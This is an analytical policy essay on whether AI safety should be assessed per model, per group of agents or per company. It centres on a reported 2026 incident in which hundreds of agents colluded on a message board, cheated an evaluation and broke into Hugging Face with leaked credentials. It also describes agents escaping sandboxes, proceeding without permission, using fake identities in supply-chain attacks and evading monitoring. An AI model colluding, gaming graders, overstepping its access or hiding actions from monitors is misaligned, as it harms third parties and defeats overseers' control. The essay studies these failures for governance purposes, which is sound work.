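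A former OpenAI safety researcher takes a similar position in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, writing that AI is not sentient but is not "simply a tool of its wielder" either. The researcher also criticises OpenAI for failing to respond adequately to three alarms. A person can therefore hold managers responsible and still think the model's training needs attention.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that a model's behaviour can distract from the people who allowed it, and their sequence of dates makes it hard to call what happened a surprise. But studying the model would not necessarily help the company's defence, because earlier tests in which similar models cheated, such as AISI's, would be good evidence that the harm was foreseeable. An investigation that ignored the model might recommend better passwords and faster responses but leave in place the training that made the agents inclined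 to cheat.

### Who should answer for the harm

The four positions lead to different answers when no large developer is centrally involved. Suppose criminals use fifty agents, running on a small company's modified copy of a public model, to send phishing emails to hospital staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor would want the hospital to have good email filters and anyone hosting the model to monitor it for misuse. They admit that such defences cost the rest of society a great deal. They think developers have a moral duty to bear part of that cost, but they know of no legal way to make developers pay.

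Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of putting duties on everyone who uses AI, and would rather put them on the largest developers. They criticise a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have required companies to assess many everyday uses of AI. On their reading, a company might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the ad. In the hospital example, however, the small company spends too little to fall under their rule, and the developer of the original model has lost control of the copy.

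Hammond and colleagues would want someone to have tested how groups of such agents behave. The criminals would not run those tests, and the small company may not have known that anyone would run fifty agents at once. Nguyen and colleagues would ask what the small company's managers knew and whether they ignored any warnings. If the managers had taken reasonable care, this approach would leave only the criminals to blame, and the police may never find them.

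Two groups that otherwise seem close also disagree about liability. Nguyen and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with approval, and Nguyen's co-author Mihir Kshirsagar commented on a draft. But Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy", while Nguyen and colleagues reject the idea that AI makes liability a new and exceptionally complex question. Both can be right about their own examples, because a stranger's phishing email is much harder to trace to a developer's decision than a break-in by the developer's own agents. They would be more likely to disagree about a case where a customer runs an agent with weak safeguards on a developer's model, both companies' decisions contribute to the harm, and neither company can see the whole system.

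## How much danger single-model tests miss

Assessing one model at a time may be enough if tests of a model predict the harm it later contributes to. The tests can fail to predict that harm because people make the model more capable afterwards, or because several agents together do what none of them would have done alone.

### When a model improves after the test

Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds of non-model gain. Inference gain comes from using more computation while a model works on a question. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers used a method that uses much more computation per answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Qwen and DeepSeek published the weights of these models, so they cannot control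 how much computation other people use to run them. But these results come from general benchmarks, which give only indirect evidence about help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Systems gain comes from tools, prompts and scaffolds. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, combines a language model with tools to find software flaws automatically, and outside groups have built similar systems. A scaffold usually costs far less than a training run, and anyone can copy it once its design is public. Goemans and colleagues expect complex scaffolds to add more when the model is better, so a scaffold that did little for one model might do a lot for its successor.

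Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers lack, such as an intelligence agency's list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Few organisations hold such assets, which limits the number of people who could misuse them.

Wide use can also create danger without making any single model more capable. If many trading agents respond to a falling price by selling, each sale can trigger more sales. Goemans and colleagues say that failures could spread this way in financial markets, and that nobody can predict such effects by examining a model.

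Developers can anticipate some of these gains better than others. Performance tends to rise fairly predictably with the computation used to run a model, so a developer can test several amounts and extrapolate. OpenAI partly does this in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which shows how scores change as the model does more reasoning. The gains from scaffolds are harder to forecast, and even the present effects of restricted assets and wide use are difficult to measure. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could get out of a model, because the model's absolute limit is increasingly hard to find.

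They still consider model-level governance necessary, and argue only that it may achieve less relative to other measures as non-model gains grow. They do not estimate how much danger model tests miss. Their first recommendation is that researchers measure how far these gains push AI systems towards dangerous capabilities.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of danger from agents acting together is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and switched off some of the safeguards it applies for customers.

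Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another in a software store they all used. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had soon worked out the answers to their tasks, but they assumed that OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they had found them. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the software. METR believes that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing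 in their answers.

The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login details that other people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for the other agents. The next morning it found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent confirmed that the method worked, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been using the message board for at least four hours.

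The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They joined in because it might help the group cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and one of its researchers told METR that this might explain the behaviour.

METR also found that the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents that were close to running out of computing budget. METR cautions that the difficulty of these goals is hard to judge without more experiments. A direct test would be to give the same tasks to agents that cannot communicate and compare how far they get.

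Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agents' records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account. The count of agents on the message board is probably more reliable than the count of agents that joined the attack, because a simple text search could identify most of those on the board. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report, but METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

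METR found that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as METR could tell, they were all OpenAI's own agents, so lack of control cannot explain a failure to test them together. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents even when a single organization governs them all.

A better explanation is that OpenAI thought it had no group to test, because it had designed the test to keep the agents apart. This explanation is less convincing for the period after late May, when an OpenAI team first noticed an agent using a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped the importance of these messages in early July. OpenAI has since promised to expand its tests of interactions between agents, which suggests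 that it already had some.

### What tests of the models could have shown

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the card, OpenAI said that during cybersecurity tests GPT-5.6 Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. After the incident, OpenAI wrote that agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

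The two statements are compatible. If Sol's 5% share is right, it ran only about 35 of the 700 attacking agents, and those 35 could use what the others had discovered. OpenAI's conclusion about Sol working alone may well have been correct, but it was a poor guide to what Sol could take part in with other agents.

No heading in the card's table of contents refers to groups of agents. The alignment chapter has headings for simulated ChatGPT use, simulated use inside OpenAI, the model's written reasoning, and "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a grader will judge its work. Some of the tests under these headings may still involve several agents. Whether the tests cover groups of agents matters for customers too, because OpenAI introduced an "ultra mode" with GPT-5.6 in which Sol passes parts of a job to other agents.

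The card did warn that in coding tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for, although it still did so rarely. OpenAI had therefore detected a tendency to exceed instructions, but it would have been much harder to infer from this that hundreds of agents would do so together.

The research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed records from the training runs that had helped to produce the model. During one run, agents increasingly explored parts of their computing environment that were off limits. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data that OpenAI had not meant agents to share, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised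 messages would have shown little change.

OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of training in which agents used an official tool to work together. When the tool was switched off, they began to communicate in other ways, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. This supports the view that the danger formed in training, even though it came from a group. It also gives some support to the EU Code of Practice, which treats collusion as a tendency of the model. OpenAI could have found warning signs by studying this one model more closely, without first assembling a large group of agents.

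A test of one model can involve many agents running on it. Since about 95% of the attackers ran on the same model, OpenAI could have tested a thousand copies together and published the results in that model's system card. The attack is therefore strong evidence against relying on tests of an agent working alone, but weaker evidence against organising assessments by model. Scheduling assessments around launches would have been a problem either way, because OpenAI never planned to launch this model.

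Test conditions also matter. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when it let them reason for longer. Some had far more computation than OpenAI's products allow, so a test at an ordinary setting could have underestimated the problem. This is like inference gain, except that the extra computation changed what the agents tended to do as well as what they could do.

Other conditions made the model look more dangerous than it would be in a product. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems it has no permission to access. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Tests of a model without these protections can therefore overstate the danger to customers, but they better reflect the danger inside the laboratory, where staff often run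 models that way.

### One agent in ten thousand

A calculation with an invented rate shows how interaction can change the amount of harm. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a harmful act during a job, and a company runs 1,200 agents that cannot affect one another. The chance that at least one of them starts is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,200 ≈ 11%

The expected number of offenders, meaning the average if the company repeated the job many times, is:

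1,200 × 1/10,000 = 0.12

Now suppose the agents can communicate, and that whenever at least one agent starts, 700 end up taking part. The chance that anything happens is still 11%, but the expected number of offenders becomes:

0.113 × 700 ≈ 79

The average has risen about 660-fold, although each agent is no more likely to start than before. The company would see no offenders in about 89 jobs out of 100 and 700 in each of the other 11, so it would never see the average of 79 in any one job.

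This also shows why testing agents one at a time would probably miss the danger. In 1,000 separate tests, the company would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful act. It would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Deploying 30,000 agents would carry the same 95% chance of a harmful act, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July.

The tendency to join is much easier to detect. For 700 of the 1,200 agents to take part, about 58% of the others have to follow the one that starts. Without running a large group, a tester could show a single agent an invented message board on which other agents were planning an attack. If the agent had a 58% chance of joining each time, ten trials would almost certainly reveal the tendency.

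Making agents less likely to join in could also do more good than making them less likely to start. If training halved each agent's chance of starting, the expected number of offenders would fall from 79 to about 41. If training instead cut the share of agents that join in from 58% to 1%, the expected number would fall to about 1.5.

Real agents would not fit these assumptions exactly. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and many may face the same impossible task, so harmful acts would probably come in clusters even without communication. A test with an invented message board would also miss some of what happened in July, when the agents divided up work and developed new methods over several days. OpenAI had reason to think of such a test after May, but a developer that had never seen agents leave messages for one another might not.

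### Dangers that single-model tests have caught

Testing one model can work well when the behaviour is common. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Astra. In a fully simulated environment, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Ten runs would have a 97% chance of showing the behaviour at least once at Astra's rate, but only about a 50% chance at Sol's.

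*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, which sells software security, gives more detail from the outside tests described in Astra's system card. Astra created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. A tester found this serious danger by examining one model, and a comparison with the previous model showed that the problem had grown. AISI's simulated attacks on company networks had also revealed large differences in ability between models.

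AISI had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often customers' agents would do this. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider this alongside the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

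Outside testers have also found unauthorised behaviour they may not have been looking for. In August 2026, AISI described behaviour by agents in its cybersecurity tests that was "possible, sustained, and new". It had told the agents to break into three connected simulated networks and given them live internet access to download tools. OpenAI says two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. METR cites AISI's account as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Realistic tests can therefore reveal some kinds of interaction, but only if the agents have a way to interact and someone checks what they did.

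A test of separate agents can miss more when the model rarely misbehaves by itself. At Astra's rate of 29.2%, about 350 of 1,200 separate agents would attack without encouragement. Even if communication drew in all the others, the number would rise only about 3.4-fold, compared with 660-fold in the example that began with 1 agent in 10,000. A model that often misbehaves alone will probably fail an ordinary test before anyone runs it in a group, but one that almost never does could pass without the tester learning how many copies would follow the first one that misbehaved.

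## What has made the unit of assessment wider

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised more testing of how its agents interact. Assessments in medicine and banking had widened similarly, when drugs and banks that had seemed safe on their own caused harm in combination.

### Medicines that people take together

Regulators approve medicines one at a time, but patients often take several at once. Terfenadine, an antihistamine, went on sale in the United States in 1985. It was safe for most people because an enzyme, mainly in the liver, broke it down before much of it could reach the heart. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks that enzyme. In some patients who took both, terfenadine built up in the blood and disturbed the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. Its maker withdrew it from the American market in 1998.

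Regulators now expect a company to look for such interactions while it develops a medicine. The international guideline, *Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), comes from ICH, a council of regulators and drug companies. It took effect in the EU in November 2024, according to EMA's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies Questions and answers* (2024).

The company first tests in the laboratory which enzymes break down the new drug and which ones the drug blocks or stimulates. If the results suggest a problem, volunteers take the drug with an index drug, a standard partner whose interaction with the enzyme is well understood. Researchers measure how much the blood level of either drug changes. The company then uses the results in its dosing advice and warnings.

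This method avoids testing every combination. A thousand medicines form 499,500 pairs, but the guideline concentrates on seven enzymes from the family that breaks down many common medicines. Checking whether each enzyme breaks down a medicine, and whether the medicine affects that enzyme, would take 14 checks per medicine, or 14,000 in total. The new drug's maker is responsible for the work and doesn't need help from the makers of the other drugs.

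The method also misses some dangers. EMA's *ICH M12 on drug interaction studies* gives recommendations for interactions that work through enzymes and transporters, the proteins that move drugs into and out of cells. But two drugs that both slow breathing can kill a patient even if neither changes the other's level in the blood.

### Banks that get into trouble together

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mainly checked whether each bank could survive its own losses. But a bank can protect itself in a way that harms others. If it sells assets to raise cash, their price may fall, which weakens other banks that hold the same assets and may lead them to sell too.

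In early 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups against the same hypothetical recession and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion or so in extra capital to absorb the losses. In 2010 Congress required regular stress tests and created a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. International rules later required the largest and most connected banks to hold extra capital because their failure would do more damage to everyone else.

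These stress tests still gave each bank a separate result, and the banks' actions did little to change the imagined recession. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England ran a different kind of exercise with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers and hedge funds. Each firm described what it would do in a sudden market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect of their answers and asked the firms to respond again. It found that some firms were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which no firm could have discovered by examining only its own plans.

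In both industries, authorities got companies to assess more than their own product or balance sheet after people had died or banks had failed. The authorities also had strong legal powers over the companies. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine, and a bank supervisor can demand more capital.

### Six changes in 2026

AI developers and lawmakers made or promised several changes of this kind in 2026. The table shows what each one widened and who is responsible for the result.

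| Change | Old unit | New unit | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, from February | A model that Anthropic plans to train or release | All released models and some internal ones | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in July | A frontier model and the developer's own report on it | The company's compliance with its safety framework | The large frontier developer |
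| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | A model that reaches a capability threshold | Kinds of work across its most capable models | OpenAI's leadership |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged in September | A model that an outside tester examines | The company's safety practices | The developer |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training, September | A model's capabilities and safeguards | A training run, with its sandbox and monitoring | The senior leader responsible for the run |
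| White House accord, September | Each company's own choice | The company's internal controls | The company, but only by a voluntary promise |

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which it promised to publish every three to six months, whether or not it was launching a model.

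The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to cover every model that Anthropic has released to the public by a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. A report includes an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, through sabotage or by automating research. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically. A report can therefore omit some models in use, such as a research model that Anthropic considers about as risky as the last one.

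Under this policy, Anthropic must still publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

In each report, Anthropic has to assess the models individually, though it can group similar ones. It then judges the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also has to describe notable changes in its safeguards since the last report and review any decisions since then to start using models internally. These last two requirements concern the company's conduct, which testers could not learn about from a model's weights.

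The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They need both bodies' approval if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review can be private. It must also obtain one when a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A model can cross that threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much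 of the increase came from AI's help. This is close to the threshold but does not show that Anthropic has crossed it, because Anthropic's definition uses a broader measure of capability and compares it with progress before AI contributed much to research.

The new policy widened the assessment but weakened Anthropic's promise to act on the results. Anthropic explained that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the published safety goals are not hard commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Readers of a Risk Report may learn more about the company's total risk than from earlier reports,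 but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop development if the risk is high.

### Pauses and training runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's August pause: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. The pause went well beyond Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped frontier models on its research computers from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then assessed each kind of work before allowing it to restart.

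OpenAI's new monitoring rule also covered reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for every model at least as capable as Sol. Staff did not have to rate a new research model as dangerous before monitoring it. This matters because OpenAI had underestimated the model behind most of the July attack and left it unmonitored.

OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training followed another agent's escape onto the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. To prepare for resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found ways to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

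One flaw they found was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A test of a model's willingness to escape could have revealed this flaw only if the test used the same software.

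On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a lasting requirement that developers produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context.

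*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development. OpenAI's later proposal called for approving the training run itself.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI planned to do this:

- The training team argues that its alignment training, sandboxing and monitoring are adequate.
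- Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in that person's performance review.

The individual veto is an important change because OpenAI's 2025 procedure let the chief executive decide on a release without the safety committee. Leaders who could lose a bonus or promotion over a bad run also have a personal reason to take warnings seriously. However, they still work for the company, and a veto helps only if one of them recognises the danger.

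OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the original guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The July attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule limited to training might not have applied to it.

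By November OpenAI had partly closed this gap. Control Room required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations. OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before its release. These reviews cover the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI's staff kept using teams of its strongest models to test whether agents that were supposed to be isolated could contact one another.

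### Outside evaluators and auditors

OpenAI decided when to begin its pauses and when its defences were good enough to end them. Other changes gave outsiders more chances to check a company's judgment, but not to overrule it.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation providing for evaluators with "employee-like access" who could independently assess a company's safety practices, WPXI reports. He also wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

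An evaluator inside a company might be able to tell whether staff ignored an alarm last month, but an outside tester who receives only a model cannot. A pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research earlier in 2026 gives some idea of what inside access can reveal. According to The Straits Times, the reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Evaluators who stay at the company could check such fixes later.

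Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires companies that have trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor for an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) attributes it to the view that companies should report on their own safety programmes and also have someone else verify them.

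MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, says auditors must check whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company must publish a summary of the results. If its framework only requires tests of models running alone, it could pass much of the audit by carrying out those tests carefully. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the auditor considered the lack of tests on groups of models a material gap.

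SB 315 moves towards the company-level regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, but two other parts of it still depend on individual models. It requires companies to publish a report before deploying each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Like California's SB 53, it also places duties only on companies that train a frontier model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

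The White House accord also applies to companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and, unlike the Illinois law, cannot be enforced in court. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps a worse relationship with the government.

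### Why these changes happened

OpenAI's pauses and training rules are the clearest response to new evidence of danger. The August pause came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI proposed safety cases eight days after the September escape. The measures also fit what went wrong, since they restricted internet access, expanded monitoring and gave specific people the power to stop a run.

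Public pressure probably mattered too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems. Google disclosed its cases after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. By the time of the evaluator pledges and the White House accord, the companies had to reassure politicians and the public as well as fix their own systems. The president behind the accord opposed binding restrictions, so a voluntary agreement also suited both sides politically.

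Anthropic introduced Risk Reports five months before the Hugging Face attack, so not every change followed the summer's incidents. SB 53, which requires developers to send the state regular summaries of internal risk, had taken effect a month before Anthropic introduced the reports and may have influenced the timing. But Anthropic deals with that law in separate documents and said it rewrote its policy because of competition. Frequent releases may also have made a regular report more practical than repeating the full analysis for every model, though Anthropic does not give that reason.

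Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by the end of May, building on the laws in California and New York and adding an audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the signing date as 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill shows that lawmakers can look beyond individual models without waiting for a disaster, although it does not show that they were worried about groups of agents.

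Anthropic's latest delay is harder to explain. Amodei said that it did not follow a specific security incident and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher safety standard. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. The delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet its shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading doesn't show why investors bought the shares, but they evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

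OpenAI was more open about its commercial interest in common rules. On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI can surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause. If every developer had to meet the same standard before going further, a careful company would fall less far behind its rivals.

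They suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A shared limit of this kind would cover more companies but would still apply to one model at a time. A hundred copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, even when they are connected to a message board.

### Agents from different developers

As published or reported, none of these changes requires a developer to test its agents with another company's. Anthropic's Risk Reports may compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, but only when Anthropic relies on that comparison to justify a high level of risk. OpenAI's isolation tests use its own agents. Embedded evaluators, the Illinois auditors and the White House accord each deal with one company's practices at a time.

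Assessing safety at the level of the company is a sensible start, because the agents in the July attack were OpenAI's and the company could change how it ran them. It will not be enough if customers soon let agents from different developers trade or share work. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives makers of connected consumer products some reason to consider such interactions, but most of the 2026 changes concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

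It can even be hard to tell whose agents were involved. KTVU reports that AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research laboratory that studied the attempts, thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. An investigator who cannot identify the developer does not know which company to ask for the agents' records or make responsible for testing them.

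Just as drug companies test new drugs with index drugs, a developer could test each new agent with a few standard partners, without other developers' help. These partners might include a seller that raises its price after every large order, or agents that use a message board to plan an attack. Researchers would first have to identify which partners reveal the most common problems, and nobody yet has a list as well founded as the list of seven enzymes. They would also have to keep updating the list of partners, because AI companies change their agents far more often than drug companies change an approved medicine.

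The Bank of England's exercise is a better model for harms that depend on what several particular companies do. A public body could collect agents from each developer and run them together, which would also reduce the competition-law risk. But the Bank already supervised many of the firms it asked to take part. An AI regulator would need either similar authority or the developers' consent.
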